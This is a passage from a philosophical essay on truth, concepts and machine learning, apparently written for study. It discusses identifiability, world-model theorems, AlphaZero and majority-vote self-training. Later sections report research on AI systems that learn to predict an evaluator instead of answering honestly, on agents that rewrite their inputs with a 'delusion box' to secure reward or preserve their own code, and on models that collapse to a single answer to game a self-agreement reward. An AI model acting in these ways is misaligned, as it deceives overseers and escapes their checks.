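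Peirce can say that the villagers are wrong because enough investigation would show it. He even allowed that the human race might believe something false throughout its existence. His answer is less convincing when the evidence is gone, as it is for the number of mushrooms in a certain wood one day a thousand years ago. It also has a problem with the order of explanation. Its toxin would presumably lead investigators to agree that the mushroom is poisonous, in which case the toxin explains their agreement and also makes the statement true. Peirce's account also doesn't obviously need more than one investigator, except because one person could not live long enough to do all the work.

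Price does not define truth, so he has no reason to say that the villagers' agreement makes them right. His norm also applies to the village as a whole. The woman can grant that her neighbours are sincere and have met all the village's standards of evidence, and still tell them they are wrong. Price notes that people have often challenged their communities' standards in this way.

In his earlier work, Rorty could say only that a later audience might find better reasons, or find it more useful to believe something else. Michael Bacon and David Macarthur defend him by arguing that a community's standards already put pressure on its members to respond to better evidence and better methods. Knowles objects that this defence depends on a change in Rorty's view in 2000, when the philosopher Bjørn Ramberg, using Davidson's triangle, persuaded him that speakers can get particular things such as snow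 right or wrong, though not "reality in itself". With that concession, Rorty can say that the villagers have got the mushroom wrong, but he is no longer relying on justification alone.

One difficulty for Price is that people might stop taking disagreement so seriously if they learned that they find fault with it only because the habit was useful to their ancestors. Price answers that we could no more stop caring about truth than about food or sex. Knowles thinks this habit might not survive the discovery unless its function was to help people track the truth about their surroundings. But then some of our talk would track the world and some would not, a division Price has always rejected.

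For mushrooms, the division seems worth accepting. It makes sense to argue with someone who thinks a poisonous mushroom is safe, because eating it will make people ill whatever they think. The practice of calling statements true may well be social, since much of it consists of endorsing and criticising what other people say, but it does not follow that a community makes the statements true.

Some statements are exceptions because they are about what a community has decided. Schlangen mentions an 1893 case in which the United States Supreme Court ruled that tomatoes were vegetables for tax purposes. The ruling made it true that they were vegetables in that sense, but it did not change the plant.

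### What people mean by "true"

Researchers have also asked people who are not philosophers what they mean by "true". The Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss concluded from a study published in 1953 that the ordinary idea of truth was not correspondence with the facts. Robert Barnard and Joseph Ulatowski reported in 2013 that how willing people were to accept correspondence as enough for truth varied with the context and with their gender. Kevin Reuter and Georg Brun found in 2022 that some people use "true" for what corresponds to reality and others for what fits with the rest of the evidence.

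*Intuitive Theories of Truth*, by Oktar, Handley-Miner and colleagues, discusses an experiment in which people knew exactly how accurate each statement was but still judged its truth differently depending on whether its source was trying to inform or deceive. This might suggest that people think truth depends partly on the speaker. But Oktar and colleagues also suggest that participants may have been reluctant to endorse a statement that could mislead others, or to lend credibility to a dishonest source. If so, the experiment shows when people are willing to call something true, which is what Price's account makes social.

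The ability to tell true statements from false ones seems to begin early. In *Letting the Truth Out*, Lightbody discusses work by Olivier Mascaro and Olivier Morin in which children as young as two could sometimes recognise a false assertion. He considers the problems this raises for Rorty and Price. The findings do not show that the children could have done this without other people, since somebody had to make the assertions.

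The surveys cannot show which theory of truth is correct, because people may use a word competently while having mistaken or conflicting ideas about what it stands for. Putnam, for example, used "elm" for years without being able to tell an elm from a beech. Only someone who thought that truth was whatever people agreed on would have to treat a survey as decisive, and even they could not settle the question with these surveys, because the respondents disagreed.

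## What mathematics says experience can and cannot settle

Even if agreement in a village does not make a mushroom safe, an individualist still has to show how much an agent could learn about mushrooms from its own experience. This is partly a mathematical problem. Many descriptions of the world may fit the same stream of experience, and mathematicians can sometimes prove which descriptions the stream rules out and which it leaves open.

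### Concepts built from similarities

In *The Logical Structure of the World* (1928), the German philosopher Rudolf Carnap made an early attempt to define all other concepts from one person's experiences. He began with momentary experiences, each taken as a whole, and one relation between them, the person's recollection that two experiences were similar in some way. He planned to define sensory qualities such as colours first. In simplified form, his method finds the largest groups of experiences in which every member resembles every other, and treats each group as the experiences that share some quality.

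The American philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in 1951 how this can go wrong. Suppose one experience contains red and blue, another blue and green, and a third green and red. Each pair shares a colour, so the method puts all three in one group, although no colour appears in all of them. The list of similarities can't reveal the mistake, because it would be the same if all three experiences contained red. The method can also miss a quality. If green appears only with red, but red also appears without green, the green experiences are just part of the larger red group, and the method never finds green. Carnap had seen that such coincidences could cause errors, but assumed they would be rare.

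The British mathematician Max Newman raised a more drastic objection in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that we know only the structure of the physical world. Suppose all we know about four mushrooms is that some relation puts them in order. That is true of any four things, because listing them defines such a relation. The same argument applies to more complicated structures, as long as there are enough things to fill the places. So a purely structural description fixes little more than how many things there are. To say more, we have to specify the relation, for example by stating that each mushroom is heavier than the next.

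Carnap had noticed a similar danger and restricted his theory to "natural" relations that a person can experience, so the theory no longer relied on structure alone. For an agent that acts, the relation between a push and what it observes afterward is a good candidate, because the agent cannot decide what it will observe by making a list.

### Two descriptions of the same data

Statisticians study a more precise version of the problem. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) defines a model as identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different distributions of data. Its example is a program that imitates a coin by drawing a number from a bell curve and reporting heads if the number is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the curve's mean divided by its spread. With the mean and spread both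 at 1, heads comes up about 84 per cent of the time. The same is true with both at 2, so no number of flips can distinguish the two settings.

The same thing can happen with concepts. Imagine that two hidden causes, heat and damp, vary from one patch of ground to another, and that an agent has two instruments, each of which responds to a mixture of both. Call the causes A and B. They are independent and follow the standard normal distribution, a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Another agent could describe the same ground with

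C = (A + B) / √2

D = (B − A) / √2

This rotates the axes by 45 degrees. C is high where the ground is warm and damp, and D is high where it is cool and damp. Both have mean 0 and variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and because they are jointly normal, this means they are independent. So C and D are also two independent standard normal causes, and anyone who knows them can work out the instrument readings exactly. However long the agents watch, their data will fit both descriptions equally well.

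The trouble comes from the shape of the normal distribution. If we plot A against B for many patches of ground, the points form a round cloud, which looks the same after a rotation. If heat and damp were instead spread evenly between two limits, the points would fill a square, and its sides would show which way the axes run. Hyvärinen and colleagues explain that independent causes can be recovered from a linear mixture in this way, apart from their order and scale, if they are not normal. But *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) points out that having just two normal causes prevents this recovery.

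Even the square does not help if the instruments can mix the causes in any way, including nonlinearly. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that any set of two or more independent causes has infinitely many alternatives with the same distribution, in which every new cause depends on every old one. A method that has only the observations cannot identify which set produced them without assumptions about both the models it considers and the data it will receive.

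Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven collections of pictures, using six methods meant to separate the underlying factors. The random starting point and the settings mattered more than the choice of method. The researchers could not identify the good models without ground truth, in this case a record of the factors behind each picture.

Their theorem concerns unordered observations, but an agent's experience also has an order in time. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe cases in which that order makes the causes identifiable again, even when the mixing is nonlinear. So an agent may be able to learn something about hidden causes just by watching how its observations change.

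### What an action adds

Suppose the agent now has a heater that raises A by 1 and leaves B unchanged. Using the heater changes only one coordinate if the agent describes the world in terms of heat and damp, but it changes both if the agent uses C and D, since C rises by 1/√2 (about 0.71) and D falls by the same amount. This difference does not by itself show that heat and damp are the real causes.

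But an agent that uses C and D can describe the heater just as accurately, as a device that changes two causes at once. Likewise, an agent that uses heat and damp would describe a device that raised C alone by 1 as changing two causes, since A and B would each rise by 0.71. The heater is evidence for heat and damp over C and D only if we assume that each action changes one cause at a time, and a real heater would probably violate that assumption by drying the ground as well.

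An agent with many devices could get some evidence for this assumption. If it tried ten and found a description in which each device changed only one of two coordinates, that would be a remarkable coincidence unless the devices acted on separate causes. But the agent would still be relying on a preference for the simpler description, and Kripke's sceptic would ask what justifies that preference.

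Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat (2019) argued in *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* that an agent has to act to discover an environment's symmetries. In *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022) studied systems whose hidden causes affect one another linearly and whose observations are a linear mixture of those causes. They proved that one intervention on each hidden cause is enough to identify the system. If even one cause goes without an intervention, different systems can produce the same data.

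von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, dropped the requirement of linearity. For two causes, they need data from the undisturbed system and from one intervention on each cause. For any number of causes, their theorem requires two different interventions on each. The learner does not have to know which cause an intervention hit, but it does have to know how many causes there are and, in the general theorem, which pairs of datasets came from the same target. The observations must determine the causes without loss. Each intervention must also act on a single cause and completely cut it off from whatever normally influences it. For two causes, von Kügelgen and colleagues also have to exclude systems in which the normal and altered mechanisms happen to match in a finely tuned way.

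A robot that pushes things around a table will rarely meet these demanding conditions exactly. Even a learner that meets them cannot recover the order or scale of the causes. Von Kügelgen and colleagues proved that this is unavoidable, because every intervention in one description has an equally simple counterpart in the reordered or rescaled description that produces the same observations. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) and *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) report the same limit in more restricted settings.

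The learner can still find out which causes affect which, and how strongly. The only open choices are whether to call heat variable one or variable two, and what units to measure it in. No fact about the ground makes one choice correct, so agents that want to compare notes have to agree on a convention, a problem that signalling games model. Other agents therefore have a real role in settling labels and units, but the convention they choose doesn't change how warm the ground is.

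### Doing without hidden causes

An agent could also avoid choosing between the two descriptions by leaving out hidden causes and describing its situation entirely by what would happen if it took various actions. Michael Littman, Sutton and Satinder Singh proposed this in 2001 and called such descriptions predictive state representations.

The basic unit is a test, such as "if I push the cup twice, it will fall". Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, writes a test T as a sequence of actions α together with a possible result W. After a history h of observations and actions, its value is

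p_T(h) = the probability of W, given h, if the agent now does α

The agent's predictive state is the list of these probabilities for a suitable set of tests. Littman, Sutton and Singh proved that in an environment with a finite number of hidden states, the agent needs at most as many tests as there are hidden states to predict everything else it could observe. The agents with different descriptions in the heater example would predict the same instrument readings with the heater on or off, so they would have the same predictive state and nothing left to disagree about.

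This suits Sutton's view of knowledge, but the slow toxin is a problem here too. If an agent's tests all end within a week, it cannot use its predictive state to tell the poisonous mushroom from a harmless one.

### What a competent agent must know

The theorems so far concern an agent that is still learning about its environment. More recent ones show what an agent must have learned if it is already good at reaching goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The rules never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as reaching one state and then another. The paper assumes that for every such goal, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent.

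Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that an observer can calculate an estimate P̂ from the agent's choices alone, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5, δ is 0.1 and n is 101, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075. With goals a hundred times as long, the error is at most about 0.0075.

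In the proof, the agent chooses between two goals. Suppose a push tips a cup over with probability 0.3. The agent can try to tip the cup at most k times in a hundred pushes, or more than k times, and its first move commits it to one of these goals. A competent agent will choose "more than 20" when k is 20 and "at most 40" when k is 40. The value of k at which its choice switches, somewhere near 30, reveals the probability.

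Richens and colleagues tried a version of the procedure in randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's main assumption, but the recovered probabilities still became more accurate as the agents achieved longer goals. Long goals matter because an agent whose goals cover only its next step can act optimally without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

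The theorem supports the individual view in one respect, since the goals involve only one agent. Richens and colleagues suggest that simple goals an agent pursues alone could produce abilities that other researchers attribute to complex social life. But the theorem concerns what a competent agent must have learned, and does not show that an agent could become competent on its own. The young seal hunter who has to copy the elders may be a case where it could not. The agent also starts with a list of states, so the theorem does not explain where the agent's concepts come from. Richens and colleagues decline to draw deeper conclusions about what the agent knows.

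Two papers from 2026 extend the result to agents that cannot see everything. In one of them, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, Cifuentes (2026) proved that the result still holds when the agent chooses partly at random and observes its environment imperfectly, provided δ is below one half. It holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. Cifuentes explains that the goals are still about the real states, so an agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals were about observations instead, an agent could be optimal without knowing the underlying world. The result would therefore not cover a lone agent whose goals all concern its own experience. Whoever gives that agent goals about unseen states has already decided what those states are.

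Nayebi avoids this by having the agent bet on tests, whose results it can observe. If a result has probability 0.8, an agent that always bets against it wins 20 per cent of the time instead of 80, and so loses three quarters of what it could have won. In general the proportion lost is

w × 4m / (1 + 2m)

where w is the probability of betting the wrong way and m is the distance between the result's probability and one half. An agent that loses little on average must therefore bet the right way on most tests that are not close to a coin flip. To do so, its memory has to separate histories that call for opposite bets. But Nayebi stresses that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to make distinctions that its tasks never test.

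### When concepts translate

Whether two agents that learn alone must end up with the same concepts depends on what counts as the same. One agent uses heat and damp, and the other uses C and D. Each can work out the other's pair of concepts exactly from its own pair, but no single concept in one pair matches a single concept in the other.

Nayebi proves that the translation as a whole must exist if both agents face the same tests, do almost as well as possible on them, and remember only distinctions that call for different confident bets. Their memories then correspond one to one. The agents do not have to communicate, but the result may not apply to two animals with different needs or two robots with different designers, because they might not face the same tests.

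In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a concept is sure to carry over to another agent. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each agent's variable must account for every connection between the parts. Alice can guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's may be, if and only if hers is a natural latent.

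1. **Mediation.** Once you know the variable, one part of the world gives you no further information about the other.
2. **Redundancy.** You can work out the variable from either part alone.

The temperature of a gas in a closed container comes close to meeting both conditions. A small region on the left gives almost the same estimate of it as one on the right, and once you know the temperature, you can learn almost nothing more about one region from the details of the other.

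Bob must have the concept too because both regions carry the information about temperature, by redundancy, and his variable has to account for everything the regions have in common. Redundancy is also necessary, because Bob could use the complete state of either region as his variable, which trivially accounts for what they have in common. Alice's variable can be a function of whichever variable Bob uses only if she can work hers out from either region alone, which is the redundancy condition.

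Wentworth and Lorell show that the theorem still holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. This matters because exact natural latents are rare. For example, two noisy thermometers in the same patch of ground will give related readings, but neither reading determines the true temperature or the other reading, so there may be no exact natural latent. With two batches of 500 readings each, the batch averages would be nearly the same, and the temperature would come much closer to being a natural latent.

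The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob already make the same predictions and divide the world into the same two parts. It shows when a translation exists, but Wentworth and Lorell say that agents who want to talk would still have to find out which words refer to which natural latents.

Natural latents also bear on Davidson's triangle. The two parts of the world can be two observations that one agent makes at different times, so a solitary agent could look for what its observations have in common, much as the walker on the hillside compares two views of a tree. But natural latents do not solve Ludwig's problem about the people watching the news. If the broadcast signal and the picture on the screen each determine the other, they carry the same information and count as the same variable in the mathematics. We can therefore use the mathematics to show that two agents have the same information,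 but not to work out which link in the causal chain their words are about.

### Whether trained networks converge

Some researchers think that AI models already show this kind of agreement. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, the idea that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world, even if their designs differ and one learned from text and another from pictures. To test this, researchers give two models matching inputs and check, for example, whether the pictures one model places nearest to a picture of a cup are also the nearest in the other.

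Part of the apparent convergence came from the way researchers measured it. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) corrected the similarity scores for chance by comparing them with scores from shuffled inputs. According to the summary of their results in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the rise in overall similarity with model size then largely disappeared. Larger models still matched each other more closely on which inputs are close neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between better performance and greater similarity appears only in a measure of shared neighbours, and that researchers disagree about what the models are converging towards.

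Shared neighbours do not settle what a representation is about either. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects this to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a model responds the same way to cups and to dimly lit bowls. It may represent cups and sometimes make mistakes, or it may represent anything that is either a cup or a dimly lit bowl. Both interpretations remain possible even if a second model responds the same way. The paper suggests looking at how a system uses its representations in a task, which makes the problem more like those of the robot and the ring.

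This evidence has another weakness in the dispute about solitary agents. People made and chose the text and captioned pictures that these models learn from, so the models may resemble each other partly because they have absorbed the same human concepts. A better test would compare agents that each learned only from their own actions.

### Training an agent to report what it believes

Even if an agent's concepts match ours, we may not be able to train it to tell us what it believes when it knows something we cannot check. In 2021 Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

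Suppose an inspector marks a system's answers about whether mushrooms are poisonous, but can detect only toxins that act within a week. All the poisonous mushrooms used in training act within that time, so the inspector never makes a mistake. A system that reports its own beliefs can get full marks, and so can one that predicts the inspector's verdict. Their answers can differ only on mushrooms with slower toxins. The first system will call such a mushroom poisonous if it has worked out that it is, while the second will call it safe because the inspector would.

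Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that feedback on behaviour cannot rule out a system that predicts the evaluator's judgement instead of answering honestly. They assume that the evaluator is always right during training but would be wrong in some other circumstances, and that the training method has no preference between systems that perform equally well. Such a method may produce an honest system but is not guaranteed to. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and a system can learn their pattern, every fully capable system will give the answers the evaluator would accept, because honest answers would score lower.

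This resembles Kripke's problem, since "poisonous" and "poisonous according to the inspector" fit all the training cases equally well, just as plus and quus fit all the woman's sums. Unlike in Kripke's problem, each system here has a definite way of answering the next question, but the trainers can't tell from past answers which system they have. The theorem also assumes that a true answer can differ from one the evaluator would accept, so the problem doesn't arise for someone who thinks truth is whatever the evaluator accepts.

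The difficulty remains with grounded rewards, because the evaluator can be a sensor instead of a person. If a sensor works perfectly in training but fails in some new situation, a system may learn to predict the sensor's readings instead of what the sensor was meant to measure. The theorem does not rule out methods that examine the system's internals, and Friedl and colleagues suggest using them to provide feedback.

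They also assume that the system and the people describe the world with the same variables, and that every question clearly refers to one of those variables. Two agents that learned separately might not meet this condition. If a system had learned C and D, somebody would have to discover that our word "heat" corresponds to (C − D)/√2 before the system could honestly say how warm the ground is.

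## Experiments with machines that learn without human answers

Friedl and colleagues proved that feedback can fail, but they did not show how often it fails when people train real systems. Researchers have now trained many systems without giving them the right answers. Something else has to score what these systems do, such as the rules of a game, a computer program or a majority vote among the system's own answers, and the results depend heavily on which method is used.

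### Rules, proofs and programs

AlphaZero, which Google DeepMind built to play chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, started with the rules and no human games. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search program uses these to look ahead and choose a move. AlphaZero plays whole games against itself, and training adjusts the network to better predict the moves the search chose and the results of the games. This let AlphaZero improve its own scoring of positions, which Deep Blue could not do, and it became a better player than any human.

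AlphaZero's opponent in training gives little support to the view that truth depends on other agents, because it is a copy of AlphaZero and never corrects it. The rules of chess end the game at checkmate, however either copy evaluated the position. People supplied those rules, along with the network's design and the search method.

*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov et al., 2022) found many strong correspondences between AlphaZero's internal representations and the concepts human players use. Unlike the models behind the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, AlphaZero can't have absorbed these concepts from human data. People learn such concepts largely from each other, but AlphaZero acquired something close to them without anyone's help, which is good evidence against the causal claim in the case of chess.

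*Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof applies a similar method to mathematics. Its proof checker uses a language called Lean. Another AI system translated about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, and AlphaProof learned by trying to prove them. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. Google DeepMind (2024) announced that AlphaProof and the company's geometry program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together solved four, enough for a silver medal.

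Mathematicians supplied the original problems and the rules of proof. If translating a problem into Lean changes its meaning, Lean will still accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. That may do little harm in training, where any provable statement is good practice, but it matters to someone who wants the original problem solved.

*Absolute Zero* (2025) goes further by having a language model set its own problems. The model proposes a short program and an input, and a computer runs the program to find the output. The computer rejects programs that don't run, are unsafe or give different outputs on different runs. The model then practises predicting the output from the program and input, finding an input that makes the program give a certain output, and working out the program from examples of inputs and outputs. For example, given the input 1, 2, 3 and a program that reverses a list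 and then drops the last item, the model should predict 3, 2.

Running the program shows what it does to 1, 2, 3, regardless of what the model predicted. But several programs can fit the same examples, so the third kind of problem is a small version of Kripke's puzzle about plus and quus. The "zero" in the name refers only to the practice problems. The model had already learned from a large amount of human text, and people chose the programming language, safety rules and kinds of problem.

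### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

If an agent forms concepts alone, other agents may not be able to learn them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*. They looked for chess concepts in AlphaZero that people did not already have and taught them to some of the world's best players.

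AlphaZero's network turns each position into a long list of numbers, called activations. Schut and colleagues represented a concept as a list of weights v, one for each activation, so that the weighted sum shows how strongly the concept is present. They chose positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred with worse lines it had considered, and looked for weights such that, at every step,

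v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

Here z⁺ stands for the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ for those in a worse one. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. Many lists of weights may satisfy these conditions, so they chose the one with the smallest total size, which tends to set most weights to zero.

Most of the candidates were not useful new concepts. To find out which could be taught, the researchers trained an earlier version of AlphaZero, the student, on positions that illustrated a concept and tested it on other positions. They required a student that, before this training, had agreed with the finished AlphaZero on fewer than a fifth of the moves, which removed 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They then removed 27.1 per cent of the remainder because activations from AlphaZero's games did not explain them better than activations from human games did.

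Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, first solved puzzles without help, then studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for the same puzzles, and finally solved new ones. Each worked on three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each phase. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
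| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and did worse on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn's advance weakened Black's king, so White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

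The study had no control group, and the later puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for strange moves in general, although Schut and colleagues think this is less likely with players this strong. "Correct" meant the move AlphaZero chose, so the grandmasters learned to agree with AlphaZero more often, which we have reason to call an improvement because AlphaZero wins games.

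Even so, the results suggest that an agent can form a concept without communicating and share it later through examples, before anyone has a word for it. They do not show that this is true of most of AlphaZero's concepts, because the researchers selected which ones to teach. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied another strong chess network and found human concepts with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper layers that contribute most to its strength.

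Someone who agrees with Davidson could say that AlphaZero had no concepts to share, and that the grandmasters formed their own from its moves. But AlphaZero's reasons for choosing those moves were the same before anyone studied them, much as Robinson said "banana" in the same way before and after he met Friday.

### Letting the majority decide

Many questions have answers that no program can check. Test-time reinforcement learning, the method of *TTRL* (2025), uses a vote instead. A language model answers the same question many times, and the most common answer counts as correct. Each answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and the others earn 0.

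Suppose we ask a model how many posts a 30-metre fence needs, with a post every 3 metres and one at each end. The right answer is 11, but it is easy to divide 30 by 3 and say 10. Suppose the model says 10 in 60 per cent of its samples, 11 in 30 per cent and something else in the rest. The vote then rewards 10. To keep the arithmetic simple, let each round of training multiply the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5. The odds of 10 start at 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and go

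1.5 → 2.25 → 3.38 → 5.06

After three rounds, the model outputs 10 about 84 per cent of the time and 11 about 12 per cent. Its average reward has risen from 0.6 to 0.84, so the training appears to be working. If a program had counted the posts and rewarded 11 instead, the same three rounds would have raised the probability of 11 from 30 to 59 per cent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this kind of failure and uses an outside tool to correct popular wrong answers.

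Taking more samples does not always correct a majority vote among a model's own answers. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways for the vote to go wrong. A small sample may not reflect the model's most frequent answer, and a larger sample will usually fix this. But if the most frequent answer is itself wrong, a larger sample makes a wrong result more likely. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40 per cent of the time. A majority of five samples will be right 32 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 only about 2 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model generally cannot detect such an error without outside supervision, because a clear majority for a wrong answer looks just as reliable as one for the right answer.

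### From better answers to the same answer

The vote nevertheless works well at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, taking the vote over 32 answers to each problem. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate as before on competition problems outside the training set. With two of the three training sets, its best accuracy was about the same as with training on the correct answers.

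The third set, DAPO, contained 17,398 harder problems. On this set, the model reached about three quarters of the final performance of a model trained with correct answers, but it peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then got worse. By step 1,200 it responded to every problem with incoherent text and the answer 1.

This happens because the reward depends only on agreement, and a model that gives the same answer to everything always agrees with itself. Giving one answer every time is also easier to learn than mathematics. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) reports the same collapse in a smaller model, whose average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 per cent. About 2.4 per cent of the problems had 1 as their correct answer, so by the end the model was right only on those.

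In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026), He, Zuo and colleagues found this rise and fall with other rewards that a model generates from its own outputs, including rewards for confidence. They argue that all such rewards strengthen what the model already tends to say, which helps if its confident answers are mostly right and harms it if they are mostly wrong. The timing of the collapse depended more on the starting model than on engineering choices. In early tests, the model improved steadily without collapse when the reward came from checking its answers to problems that are hard to solve but easy to check.

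The fence example exaggerates the harm from a single wrong vote. Wilson (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, notes that a model uses the same parameters for every problem, so at practical batch sizes a problem's own label accounts for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's output on that problem. If the wrong votes push the parameters in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out. Wilson measured this in five models and found that the errors were as unrelated as random ones, though training with correct answers still gave better final results. This may also explain why collapse is so damaging, since votes for 1 on every problem all push the parameters in the same direction.

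Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to delay or avoid collapse. Training on the easiest third of the problems helped, and so did stopping when accuracy fell on a small set of problems with known answers, though stopping this way requires human answers. They also took all the votes from the original model before training and kept them fixed, so the model being trained could not raise its reward by changing the majority answer. The model then has a standard it can fail to meet, as does the woman who checks her use of "plus" against her earlier self. But if the original model's most common answer was that the fence needs 10 posts, training will keep rewarding that wrong answer.

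### What the answer key takes for granted

The collapse does not refute the idea that truth is a kind of agreement, because all the votes came from one model and shared its mistakes. Wittgenstein compared the diarist to someone who buys several copies of the same morning paper to check that what it printed is true, and counting these votes is the same kind of check. Peirce's investigators, by contrast, use different methods and keep looking for new evidence.

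A defender of the social view might cite this result as support, since a model with nobody to correct it ended up with whatever seemed right to it. An individualist can answer that a person working alone would have found the mistake by counting the fence posts, as well as another speaker would have.

The experiments cannot settle what truth is, because running them requires assuming a standard of truth. The researchers compared the model's answers with an answer key to find that accuracy had fallen to 2.4 per cent. Some philosophers think the key is right because of facts about numbers, while others think it is right because investigators would eventually agree on it. Both groups would expect the same results. The experiments can, however, test which checks keep a system's answers close to the key.

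### Rewards from a coin toss

Even with an answer key, a rising score does not show that a model learned from its rewards. In 2025 Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) reports that models in this family also improved when rewarded for the format of an answer or for wrong answers. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

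A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the improvement must come from somewhere else. *Checking the Checkers* describes three competing explanations:

- **Existing habits.** The training algorithm limits the size of each change, a step called clipping. This may strengthen what the model already tends to do, which in this case includes reasoning in the style of computer code.
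- **Memorised problems.** Given the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500, the Qwen model can reproduce the rest for 54.6 per cent of them, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. It may therefore be recalling answers it has already seen.
- **Model strength.** The effect of clipping may be too small to matter, and some strong models outside the Qwen family also improve.

The starting score may matter too, because Qwen's mathematical models are very sensitive to the format of their instructions, as *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) points out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes training an OLMo-2 model on strings of random tokens with coin-toss rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the strings came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. This suggests that instructions can bring out an ability the model already has, and that random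 changes then sometimes strengthen it.

These findings also weaken the evidence for majority voting, because Shafayat and colleagues used the same Qwen model for their main results. Their tests included the AIME 2025 competition, where the gains from random rewards largely disappeared, so their improvement is probably not all the kind that random rewards can produce. But their second model was also from the Qwen family. To show that a model has learned from a check, researchers need to compare it with one trained on random rewards, preferably in several model families and on problems newer than the models.

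### When the agent can reach the check

A check is external only as long as the agent cannot control the result. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, considered idealised agents that could rewrite their own observations with a device they called a delusion box. LessWrong's *delusion box* page explains that a reinforcement learning agent whose goal depends only on its inputs would replace them with whatever signals the highest reward, regardless of what happened outside. Ring and Orseau showed that under reasonable conditions such an agent behaves as if its only task were to preserve its own code, presumably because nothing else could threaten its reward.

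Ring and Orseau also analysed agents that seek to reach a particular goal, make accurate predictions or gain knowledge. An agent that cares only about accurate predictions has a reason to use the box to choose its own observations, since it can then predict them easily. They concluded that only the knowledge-seeking agent behaved entirely as expected. That agent has little use for the box, because it learns nothing new from observations it has written itself.

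A difficulty for the individual view is that an agent can sometimes control the result its beliefs are checked against. A robot cannot make a prediction come true by believing it, but if it predicts that its bumper will register no contact, it can guarantee that result by disconnecting the bumper. A model that trains on its own majority vote doesn't even need to tamper with anything, because its answers determine what counts as correct. AlphaZero has no such control over what counts as a win, because no legal move changes the rules of chess.

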